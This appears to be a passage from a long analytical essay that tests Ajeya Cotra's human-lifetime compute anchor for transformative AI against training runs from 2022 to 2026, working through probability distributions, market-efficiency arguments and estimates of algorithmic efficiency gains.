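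More revenue alone would not make current models transformative. If a tool can do only part of most jobs, businesses could adopt it wherever it is profitable and still see only a modest gain. Slow adoption explains the absence of transformative growth only if current models are already good enough to produce it.

### Cannell's reading of GPT-4

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, thinks training compute predicts when machines will match people, and that GPT-4 confirmed this. Before GPT-4's release, Cannell proposed that the capability of a brain or neural network is roughly proportional to the total compute it uses in learning, provided its design is efficient. Cannell compared 17 systems, including a roundworm, honeybee, raven, human and several neural networks, and found that their ranking by compute broadly matched their ranking by ability.

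In this comparison, a raven's brain uses about 2e22 operations in learning and a human brain uses about 1e25, which is ten times Cotra's figure for humans. GPT-3's training compute falls between the two. Cannell expected AI to become roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032.

After GPT-4 came out, Cannell described it as an early form of general intelligence. It had a wider range of knowledge and mental skills than any one person, though it was worse than human experts at carrying out work. GPT-4's training used 21 lifetimes of compute by Cotra's estimate but only about two by Cannell's. Cannell thought developers probably now had enough compute, but that they still needed better software. On this view, the lifetime anchor was about right for capability, even though the economy had not changed.

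GPT-4 could write code, translate and answer questions in most academic subjects better than any earlier system. If Cotra had hypothesized only that a few human lifetimes of compute would produce a program with very broad knowledge, the hypothesis would look correct today.

But the ranking relies on Cannell's judgement of how a program that only handles text compares with an animal that has to find food. Benchmark scores also give no indication that GPT-4 had reached any natural level, since models have gained far more points since GPT-4 than between PaLM and GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index, PaLM scored 115, GPT-4 scored 126 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 a year later.

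A more basic objection is that Cotra's hypothesis was about the compute needed for a system that could transform the economy, and the weakness Cannell conceded, in carrying out work, matters most for that. Companies have been able to pay for GPT-4 or something better since March 2023, but nobody has found a way to automate most jobs with GPT-4. Cannell's reading applies the anchor's number to a less demanding goal, because GPT-4 could be a general intelligence in his sense while still being far from transformative in Cotra's.

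### Why the premise needs a date

A model affects growth some time after its training, because people have to learn what it can do and reorganise their work around it. "Transformative AI did not follow" therefore describes only what had happened by a certain date. By December 2026, PaLM had been public for four years and eight months, GPT-4 for three years and nine months, and Grok 4 for only one year and five months.

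How much ordinary growth figures count against a model being transformative depends on how long a transformative model would normally take to raise growth. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model had a 60% chance of visibly raising growth in the time since GPT-4's release and a 20% chance in the time since Grok 4's. The figures would then multiply the odds that GPT-4 was transformative by 0.4 and the odds that Grok 4 was by 0.8, a small change.

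Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. On that view, ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence about whether such AI exists. Cotra suggests tracking progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics. If AI automated all the intellectual work in those fields, the measure would be how many years of progress at the old pace they made in each calendar year.

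For older models, years of use provide better evidence than economic growth does, because people now know the models' limits. GPT-4 could not reliably finish long pieces of work, and faster adoption would not have changed that. The premise that training runs have not produced transformative AI is therefore secure for the runs of 2022 and 2023. It is weaker for the best models of late 2026, which can do much more and which businesses have had for only a few months. Even so, METR found that AI can't yet make major contributions to model training on its own, which suggests that Anthropic, at least, did not have PASTA in October.

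If Kokotajlo is right and superintelligence arrives in 2027, the premise that transformative AI has failed to arrive will soon be out of date. Its arrival would show that transformative AI took more than a few lifetimes of compute with the methods of 2022, but not whether a few hundred or a few thousand lifetimes would have been enough. It would not show that PaLM or GPT-4 had used enough compute, since the model responsible would have newer algorithms and probably a much larger training run.

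## What the lifetime anchor predicted

The argument's third premise is that transformative AI would have followed the large training runs if the lifetime anchor were right. Whether that is true depends on what the anchor means. Writers connect the figure of 1e24 FLOP with at least three claims:

- Training transformative AI takes at least 1e24 FLOP.
- 1e24 FLOP is enough to train transformative AI.
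- The lifetime figure is the best guide to the amount needed, but with 2020 algorithms that amount is as likely to be above 1e27 FLOP as below it.

Only the claim with the median of 1e27 is Cotra's hypothesis.

If 1e24 FLOP is a minimum, only a transformative model trained with less compute would refute it, so the runs since 2022 do not. Alexander's explanation for the absence of human-level AI leads to this view. If evolution did part of the training of the human brain, a developer who starts from random parameters needs compute for that part as well as for one lifetime of learning. But 1e24 may not be a true minimum, because a computer can sometimes reach a result more directly than a brain. For example, thirty neurons wired in a loop might produce a rhythm that a program can produce with a single sine function. A learning program with many such shortcuts could need less compute than a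 brain.

The runs count heavily against the claim that 1e24 FLOP is enough to train transformative AI. Developers have trained dozens of models with more than ten times that amount, and people have had years to find out what the older ones can do. The claim is now defensible only in a weaker form, for example that 1e24 FLOP would be enough with a learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet, which existing training runs don't test.

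Summaries of Cotra's report can give the impression that she expected about one lifetime of compute to be enough for transformative AI. Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten listed the lifetime anchor as 1e24 FLOP, without the adjustment that raises the median to 1e27. Epoch AI's summary first defined the anchor as training compute equal to the brain's compute from birth to age 32, and gave the higher medians later. An early version of Cotra's model did assume about one lifetime, but she changed this to about 1,000 lifetimes because one seemed much less likely. Alexander's point that OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident is a good objection to the early version.

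### How Cotra built the distribution

For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = (brain FLOP/s) × (1e9 seconds) × (inefficiency factor)

The lifetime anchor treats both the brain's speed and the inefficiency factor, which allows for the shortcomings of 2020 algorithms, as probability distributions. The distribution for speed is centred on 1e15 FLOP/s. The inefficiency factor has a median of about 1,000, which raises the overall median from 1e24 to about 1e27 FLOP.

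Cotra gave the factor a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. In an ordinary bell curve, that would put about two thirds of the probability between 0.01 and 100 million. But she skewed the curve to the right, so very high values are more likely than equally extreme low ones. Uncertainty about the brain's speed matters much less. If it is about two orders of magnitude, it widens the combined spread only from 5 to about 5.4 orders of magnitude, because independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

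Cotra had four reasons for placing the median above one lifetime:

- Models need far more experience than people. GPT-3 read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar played about 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft, but neither was transformative.
- Larger models cost more in two ways. Cotra expected a transformative model to use about ten times as much compute per second as a brain. Such a model would probably also have more parameters and need more data, so a tenfold increase in compute per second would raise training compute about a hundredfold.
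- Human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterparts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a brief comparison and found that artefacts were roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost, but only 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they use. Cotra thought that training a model was more like manufacturing an artefact than running one.
- Babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and physical objects. A developer would have to build these into a model or spend compute on learning them.

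She wrote that she chose three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily". The number is at least reasonable, because a model that used ten times a brain's compute per second and needed 100 lifetimes of experience, as GPT-3 did, would take 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime.

The comparison with manufacturing is the weakest of the four reasons, because it may count the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is an estimate of what a computer would need to match the brain, so it already includes some of the inefficiency of doing the brain's work on human-made hardware. But the evidence about data would justify a large factor even without this comparison.

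The brain's efficiency can also lead people to overestimate how hard transformative AI is to build. Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution typically produces complex, efficient designs even where simple, inefficient ones would work almost as well for human purposes. He concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that transformative AI will be difficult, and offers this as weak support for using the human lifetime as a milestone. This supports the anchor but not a factor of one, since a simple, inefficient design could still need thousands of lifetimes of compute.

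### Why the hypothesis is hard to refute

Training Grok 4 took about half the compute of Cotra's original median. If the hypothesis were right and the algorithms of 2020 were still in use, transformative AI would probably not exist yet. The third premise is therefore false for Cotra's version of the anchor, at least before adjusting for better algorithms.

Larger runs would not settle the matter quickly either, because the distribution is so wide. The next table shows how much of the hypothesis's probability a developer would eliminate by proving that a given amount of compute is not enough. It leaves out the skew and uses bell curves with a median of 1e27 FLOP and spreads measured in orders of magnitude.

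| Compute proved insufficient (FLOP) | Eliminated with a spread of 1 | Eliminated with a spread of 3 | Eliminated with a spread of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 0.1% | 16% | 27% |
| 1e25 | 2% | 25% | 34% |
| 5e26 (Grok 4) | 38% | 46% | 48% |
| 1e28 | 84% | 63% | 58% |
| 1e30 | 99.9% | 84% | 73% |
| 1e32 | over 99.9% | 95% | 84% |

With a spread of one order of magnitude, failure at 1e28 FLOP would rule out 84% of the hypothesis's probability. With a spread of five orders of magnitude, ruling out the same share would require failure at 1e32 FLOP, 200,000 times Grok 4's training compute. A wider spread puts more probability on small amounts of compute, so failed small runs rule out more of it, but the remaining probability then falls only slowly as larger runs fail.

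The part of the lifetime hypothesis that has not been ruled out also has less and less to do with a human lifetime. At 1e32 FLOP, a model would use 100 million lifetimes of compute. Cotra's short-horizon neural network hypothesis, which extrapolates from existing models instead of human learning, has a median of about 1e31 FLOP. If transformative AI needed about that much, the result would be consistent with both hypotheses, but few people would take it as evidence that machines learn about as efficiently as humans.

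#### What a failed run can prove

A failed run shows only that one developer's design, data and training tasks did not work, although the table assumes that a run can prove its compute insufficient. Cotra's hypothesis concerns what researchers could achieve with 2020 algorithms after about two to five years of effort, so the first model above a given level of compute does not fully test that level.

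Cotra thought the lifetime anchor hypothesis was most plausible for a fairly small model that gets feedback very quickly. It would use 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, have a similar number of parameters, and learn from a task with one to ten seconds of experience per data point. She considered this unlikely, partly because it would require an architecture much more efficient than the brain.

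PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B resemble that description. Each has roughly 5e11 parameters and learned mainly by predicting the next token, which gives almost immediate feedback. Large language models are therefore a fairly direct test of whether a small model with quick feedback can become transformative on a few lifetimes of compute. The models of 2022 to 2024 did not become transformative.

Cotra also wrote that a much larger model, with about 1e15 parameters, could succeed if researchers found a way for it to learn from far less data than current trends suggest it would need. She thought this unlikely too, and knew of no plausible way to achieve it quickly. Nobody has trained a model of that size, so language models with a few hundred billion parameters provide little direct evidence about this possibility. But years of work on them have not produced a method that learns from as little data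 as a child does, which makes it look less likely.

### Cotra's own update against the anchor

Cotra also changed her probability distributions because of her 2020 argument from AlphaStar that if training a transformative model were cheap, some company would already have trained one.

She set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP, AlphaStar's training compute, to zero. She left the probability above 1e27 FLOP unchanged, and between the two she applied a discount that shrank steadily on a logarithmic scale. The simplest version of that rule is

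share of probability kept = (log₁₀ C − 23) / 4

where C is a training compute between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP. This keeps a quarter of the original probability at 1e24, half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26. Cotra then rescaled what was left so that it again added up to 100%.

The discount depends on how much the experiment would have cost. At Cotra's 2020 price of about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, 1e24 FLOP cost $10 million, which many companies could have risked on a promising idea. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion. Nobody would have expected a company to risk that much on an unproven method, so the absence of such a run was no evidence about whether the method would work.

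The change removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and raised its median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. The short-horizon hypothesis lost about 10% of its probability, and each of the others lost less than 5%. Cotra later described the evidence against the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two, although a 30% loss is a factor of only about 1.4.

These results also help show how wide Cotra's distribution was. Applying the same discount to the bell curves in the table removes 27% of the probability from the curve with a spread of three and raises its median to about 1e28, close to what she reported. The curve with a spread of five loses 35%, and its median rises to about 2e29. The column for a spread of three is therefore probably the better guide to her hypothesis, even though she gave the inefficiency factor a spread of about five.

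After the discount, both of those curves have only about 1% of their remaining probability below 1e24 FLOP. Someone who accepted Cotra's final version of the hypothesis would therefore have learned very little from PaLM's failure to transform the economy. Proof that Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP was insufficient would eliminate between a fifth and just over a quarter of the remaining probability. Both figures treat a FLOP in 2025 as equal to one in 2020, which understates the effective compute of more recent runs because algorithms have improved.

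Cotra had already taken into account that companies had not built transformative AI by 2020 when she chose her 5% weight and her median of 1e28. Starting from those numbers and then using the same fact against the hypothesis would count it twice. The later runs are new evidence because companies have now used the compute, whereas in 2020 Cotra had to infer that such runs would fail from the fact that nobody had thought them worth trying.

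### Would companies have found it?

Cotra's inference relies on a loose form of the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information and that large, easy profits rarely go unclaimed. She wrote that if the lifetime hypothesis were true, AI companies and the inputs to AI research would be "radically mispriced". For the inference to work, companies had to know how to turn the compute into a transformative model and recognize that doing so would be profitable.

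The first assumption is doubtful, because a company can have enough compute for a valuable training method without knowing about the method. The reinforcement learning behind o1 took so little compute that OpenAI almost certainly had enough for it when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but it didn't release o1 until 2024. If the best-known AI company took more than a year to bring a very useful training method to market, the absence of transformative AI in 2020 was weak evidence that nobody could have trained it with the compute then available.

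This objection matters more for the general idea that a human lifetime of compute could be enough than for the hypothesis as Cotra defined it. Her estimates assume 2020 algorithms plus a few years of work, so they exclude methods that would take decades to discover. Companies can't profit from an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Someone who thinks the brain uses a fundamentally different learning algorithm can therefore accept everything Cotra inferred from the market and still believe that 1e24 FLOP would be enough once researchers understood that algorithm.

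The assumption about profit is more plausible at the low end of the range. A company doesn't need to be confident of success to spend $10 million on something that might transform the world economy. Before spending $1 billion it would want good evidence, and in 2020 there was still little evidence that larger language models would be worth that much. Cotra's discount allows for this by shrinking as the cost rises, but she chose the exact rate by judgement and called the whole procedure a loose approximation.

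Cotra had another reason to doubt that transformative AI was within reach: technologies usually improve gradually. If a model only slightly larger than those of 2020 could be transformative, the annual value added by AI would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and world growth from 3% to 30%, without passing through the levels in between. She expected AI to be adding much more value before it became transformative.

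Later events support Cotra's conclusion about the low end of the range, even if companies in 2020 knew too little for their inaction to prove it. Developers have now spent the compute that was hypothetical when she wrote, and their models bring in large revenues but have not raised economic growth to anything like 30%. Gradual progress would produce an intermediate stage like this whether transformative AI is two years away or twenty.

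The time needed to find good methods also explains the absence of transformative AI less well now, because the time since PaLM's release is close to the upper end of the two to five years that Cotra allowed for this research. But developers have been able to study runs above 1e26 FLOP only since 2025, so most of that period is still to come for those runs.

### The other anchors

The large runs provide even less evidence about Cotra's other hypotheses, to which she gave 85% of her probability. The next table compares each hypothesis's median with Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP.

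| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before the discount | 1e27 | 2 |
| Lifetime, after the discount | 1e28 | 20 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 20,000 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 6 million |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 60 million |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 200 billion |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 200 trillion |

No known run has reached any of these medians. If Nesov's estimate of 1.5e27 FLOP for Anthropic's next model is right, that model will be the first to pass the original lifetime median, in 2027, unless Claude Mythos already has.

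Forecasters did not expect developers to reach the medians by now. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* projected that the largest run of 2025 would use about 8e25 FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4e26, and that runs would pass the lowest anchor's median around August 2030 without better algorithms. Grok 4 used about six times the central projection for 2025. Epoch must have used a somewhat higher median than Cotra's 1e28, because its projection for 2030 was about 5e28. Even so, someone who accepted the lifetime hypothesis would not have expected larger training runs alone to produce transformative AI by 2025.

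In his 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considered one of the higher anchors, the one with a horizon of seconds, "ruled out" because current models can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but are not yet general human-level AI. But Cotra's horizon is the delay before a learner gets feedback, which can be much shorter than the tasks it later performs. A model trained on next-token prediction may learn skills that it can use in tasks that take hours. Under the short-horizon hypothesis, this kind of training could produce a transformative model at around 1e31 FLOP, and no developer has come within a factor of 1,000 of that.

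## Converting later training runs into 2020 terms

Cotra's median of 1e27 FLOP is the compute she thought training would need with the algorithms of 2020. Algorithms have improved since then, so Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP achieved more in 2025 than the same amount would have achieved in 2020. Forecasters allow for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year:

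effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since 2020

If a 2025 algorithm needs a tenth of the compute to match a 2020 algorithm's performance, the gain is 10, and a 2025 run of 1e26 FLOP counts as 1e27 FLOP in 2020 terms. Open Philanthropy used the same factor of ten as an illustration when summarizing Tom Davidson's 2023 forecasting model, which built on Cotra's.

Grok 4 exceeds Cotra's original median if algorithms became at least twice as efficient in the five years before its release, or about 15% more efficient each year. Nearly every estimate of algorithmic progress is higher than that. Exceeding 1e28 FLOP, her median after the discount for untried cheap runs, would take a 20-fold gain, or about 1.8× a year. It is much less clear that algorithms improved that fast.

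### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as the factor f by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old algorithm needs C FLOP, the new one needs C/f. The gain can depend on C, so an algorithm may be three times as efficient as the old one in a small run and thirty times as efficient in a large one. Most estimates assume that the gain is the same at every scale.

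One way to measure progress is to pick a level of performance and track how fast the least compute any model has used to reach it falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its main estimate. It also tracks how much capability rose over time among models with nearly the same training compute. The other common method is to fit a statistical model to the compute, release date and performance of many systems.

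Both methods have little data to work with, and differences between developers can look like progress over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. It is more likely that OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI than that methods improved fivefold in a month, a rate that would compound to more than 200-million-fold a year. The statistical approach often assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make one of its best-known growth estimates as much as nine times slower.

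### Cotra's rate and Epoch AI's

In a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra says she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the amount required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency improved 1.7× a year.

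Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, about 1.3× a year. She pointed out that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark. Nobody can measure how much compute a transformative model would take until someone has trained one, so improvements would have to come from work on other tasks. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

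In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model that compared its assumptions and Cotra's with Epoch AI's data. The largest discrepancy was in algorithmic progress, which the forecasters had assumed was about 1.3× a year and Epoch put at 3×. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Scott Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while progress on harder tasks is faster.

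Epoch's 3× rate describes language model pretraining, while Cotra's 1.3× was a guess about a transformative task. The comparison therefore shows that she was wrong only to the extent that better pretraining also reduces the compute needed to train transformative AI.

The 3× figure is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.5× to 64×. Epoch AI lists other estimates of 6× and 16×. Its author's best guess, which includes the training that follows pretraining, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The author finds this hard to reconcile with the history of the models, because at 10× a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms don't look that different.

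A simpler comparison starts from GPT-3, which was trained with 2020 methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency improved by 2× to 5× a year. That range includes 3× but not Cotra's 1.3×, though it is based on a single test.

### Grok 4 in 2020 terms

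Progress of 1.3× a year compounds to 3.7× over five years, and 3× a year compounds to 243×. The next table applies both rates to several models, counting from mid-2020. The last row is a hypothetical run at 1e26 FLOP, more than most Claude models of 2026 used in training.

| Model | Years since mid-2020 | Training compute (FLOP) | In 2020 terms at 1.3× a year | In 2020 terms at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
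| GPT-4 | 2.7 | 2.1e25 | 4e25 | 4e26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 3.8e25 | 1.1e26 | 3.1e27 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 5e26 | 1.9e27 | 1.2e29 |
| Claude model of mid-2026 | 6 | at most 1e26 | at most 5e26 | at most 7e28 |

Grok 4 exceeds the original median of 1e27 FLOP at both rates, but exceeds the discounted median of 1e28 only at the faster rate. GPT-4, whose limits people know much better, is below both medians even at 3× a year.

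The Claude row shows a weakness of applying one rate to every developer. Some Claude models that used less than 1e26 FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, yet the table puts them below Grok 4. A model trained with a fifth as much compute as Grok 4 would need algorithms five times as efficient to match its effective compute. Anthropic may have had such an advantage over xAI, but an industry average wouldn't reflect it.

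The same rates determine when better algorithms would cancel out the 1,000-fold allowance for the shortcomings of 2020 algorithms. At 3× a year, a 1,000-fold improvement takes 6.3 years, so by late 2026 the median requirement would have fallen from 1e27 FLOP to 1e24. That is one human lifetime of compute and costs about $1.4 million. If the hypothesis and the rate were both right, there would be an even chance that many companies could already afford to train a transformative model. At 1.3× a year, the same improvement takes 26 years, until about 2046.

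### How far the probability falls

Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis a 5% probability. A simplified calculation shows roughly how much of that should remain. It uses a symmetric bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1e27 FLOP and a spread of five orders of magnitude. It also assumes that Grok 4 has proved its effective compute insufficient and that this result leaves the other hypotheses unaffected. The new probability is then

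new weight = (0.05 × share left) / (0.05 × share left + 0.95)

With a gain of 3× a year, Grok 4's training run converts to 1.2e29 FLOP, which is 2.1 orders of magnitude above the median. About 34% of the curve lies above that point, and the weight falls from 5% to 1.8%. With a gain of 1.3× a year, 48% of the curve lies above the converted figure and the weight falls to 2.5%. Without any conversion, the weight would fall to 2.7%. Even a 243-fold gain makes only a modest difference because the curve is so wide.

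This calculation overstates the fall because Cotra had already applied her discount for untried cheap runs when she chose the 5% weight. The next table shows the result with different starting curves and adds a column for Epoch AI's guess of 10× a year.

| Starting curve | 1.3× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 5, nothing excluded | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Spread of 5, all below 1e24 excluded | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
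| Spread of 5, Cotra's discount applied | 3.7% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Spread of 3, Cotra's discount applied | 3.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The two rows with Cotra's discount are the fairest, and at 3× a year they give a weight of about 2% to 3%. But Grok 4 has been available for less than a year and a half, and it was one company's attempt. If the chance that someone would have found a successful method at that level by now were only 50%, the weight in those two rows would be 3% to 4%.

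The assumption about the other hypotheses also fails at high rates. At 3× a year, Grok 4's effective compute is about 80 times below the short-horizon neural network hypothesis's median of 1e31 FLOP. At 10× a year, it would be 5e31 FLOP, which is above that median. The same evidence would then count against both hypotheses, so it would weaken the lifetime hypothesis less than the last column suggests.

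### Whether the gains depend on scale

Using a single yearly rate assumes that better algorithms help large and small runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. An earlier study, the source of Epoch's 3×, had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without specific inventions to see which were responsible.

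Most of the inventions made little difference, and few doubled efficiency. Together, all the changes tested made a small modern model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that led language modelling before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the inventions' effects partly overlap.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, however. In the scaling experiments, it was 7.9-fold at an easy level of text prediction and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain for an early Transformer. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 contributed another 3.7-fold gain by correcting earlier advice that put too much compute into parameters and too little into data. With the smaller inventions, the total gain is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1× a year.

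A developer can therefore adopt an invention once and appear to make algorithmic progress for years only by training larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates this with a world where developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. The usual method would still show continuing algorithmic progress, because it compares each new model with an LSTM, which would fall further behind as training runs grew.

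GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so a conversion into 2020 terms shouldn't count the study's largest gain, which came from the switch to that architecture. The remaining gains are 3.7-fold from Chinchilla and 2.6-fold from the smaller inventions, some of which also predate 2020. Together they come to about tenfold, which would put Grok 4 at 5e27 FLOP, between Cotra's two medians.

That total excludes gains from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at up to threefold, and from everything invented after 2023. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Multiplying all of these together gives about 300, close to the 243 from five years at 3×. The agreement may be partly luck, since multiplying gains this way tends to overestimate their combined effect.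 But it suggests that 3× a year is reasonable for tasks where reasoning training helps, and too high for pretraining alone.

There is little evidence on whether progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, and their result for 2023 extrapolates the trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. If the trend changes within that untested range, the true gain could be much larger or smaller. Data from real models can't yet settle the question either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few suitable models of different sizes to test it.

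### How much of the progress is better data

Patel and Han measured progress from 2019 to 2025 more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took a published model design and a public text collection from each period and trained models on different combinations, using up to 1e19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year. At that rate, Grok 4 would be at about 5e27 FLOP in 2020 terms, almost the same as the estimate from Chinchilla and the smaller inventions.

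These runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Patel and Han also think that efficiency is the wrong measure of what model designers achieved, because many of the designers' inventions kept large training runs from failing. A developer in 2020 may have had no way to complete a run of 1e29 FLOP, even with unlimited money, so the converted figure of 1.2e29 for Grok 4 may describe a run that was impossible at the time.

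*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gets similarly low numbers with a different method. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The article suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data, though this breakdown is a guess by someone who has never trained a language model. Only the improvements in learning algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP. Together they make 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

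Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from data. He describes 2022 to 2024 as mostly a period of larger models and more data, but sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. He attributes even the recent success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because a model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes before it can learn from rewards.

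If most of the gain comes from data, some of it may reflect how compute is counted. When a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation, the total usually leaves out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. That gain of more than 30-fold excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability but does little to help a developer reach a higher one. The lifetime argument depends on reaching a higher level, since no transformative model exists to distill.

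### Magic's result

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, reports a much larger gain than any of these yearly rates would suggest. Magic says it matched the base model (the model after pretraining only) of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. It says the run cost about $500,000 and used about half of GPT-3's training compute, which is about a sixth of human lifetime compute. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute, and this model predicted text better than any public base model the company tested.

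Magic measured how well each model predicts text it has not seen, including private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems. It removed test documents that overlapped too closely with its training data, and another company, Fireworks, confirmed the comparison models' scores. Magic was still evaluating its own product on tests it chose. The advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro also varied by subject, from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the advantage in mathematical reasoning was 15-fold.

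According to Magic, the gain is the product of tens of changes to the architecture, training method and data. This fits the view that no single invention since the Transformer has mattered as much as it did. Magic also found that many changes that help tiny models do nothing for large ones. This is a reason for caution about small experiments, such as those of Gundlach and colleagues and of Patel and Han, which could miss gains that appear only in larger models or find gains that disappear in them.

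If the result holds for other kinds of ability, less than one human lifetime of compute is now enough to pretrain a model comparable to a leading open model of 2026. Pretraining such a model with 2020 methods would have taken far more than the roughly eight lifetimes that Magic's figures imply for DeepSeek. However, neither this model nor DeepSeek's is transformative.

### From text prediction to transformative tasks

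Better text prediction does not always mean a more capable model. In Patel and Han's experiments, the NeoX model design predicted text better than GPT-2's design but scored lower on the benchmarks in the largest runs, though noise in the scores may explain the difference. A measure based only on text prediction also misses gains from later stages, such as reasoning training, and may count gains with little practical value.

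A hypothetical example illustrates Cotra's concern about separate skills. Suppose that half the compute for a transformative model goes into learning language and half into learning to carry out long projects. If the compute needed for language falls by a factor of 100 and the compute for long projects only halves, the total falls by a factor of just under four. Long projects, the skill that improved more slowly, would then account for nearly all of the remaining compute, so even eliminating the compute for language would barely reduce the total.

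Learning language may help unusually much with other skills, since models trained mainly on text can also write software and prove theorems. A rate of 1.3× therefore looks too low for the kinds of work that AI already does well. No comparable measurement exists for long projects or physical work, and a transformative model would probably need to be good at both. Companies also choose training data to suit the tests they care about, so progress on benchmarks is probably faster than progress on everything else.

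### Whether the gap belonged to 2020

These conversions all assume that Cotra's allowance for inefficient algorithms described the state of machine learning in 2020. David Schneider-Joseph questioned this in a comment that Scott Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that human technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

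The objection is weaker for the lifetime hypothesis, because some of Cotra's reasons for its 1,000-fold allowance came from the models of the time, such as the 100 lifetimes of text that GPT-3 was trained on. But she also relied on the comparison with manufactured objects, which isn't tied to any particular year. If 2020 algorithms were a million times less efficient than human learning, the requirement in 2020 terms was 1e30 FLOP. Grok 4 would then have fallen short by a factor of eight even if algorithmic efficiency had improved 3× a year, and after six years of fast progress a developer would still need about 1,000 human lifetimes of compute.

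## How much less efficiently models learn than people

GPT-3's training took about a third of the human lifetime figure, but GPT-3 used that compute very differently from a brain.

| | GPT-3 | Human brain to age 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of experience | 3e11 tokens | 1e9 seconds |
| Compute per token or second (FLOP) | 1e12 | 1e15 |
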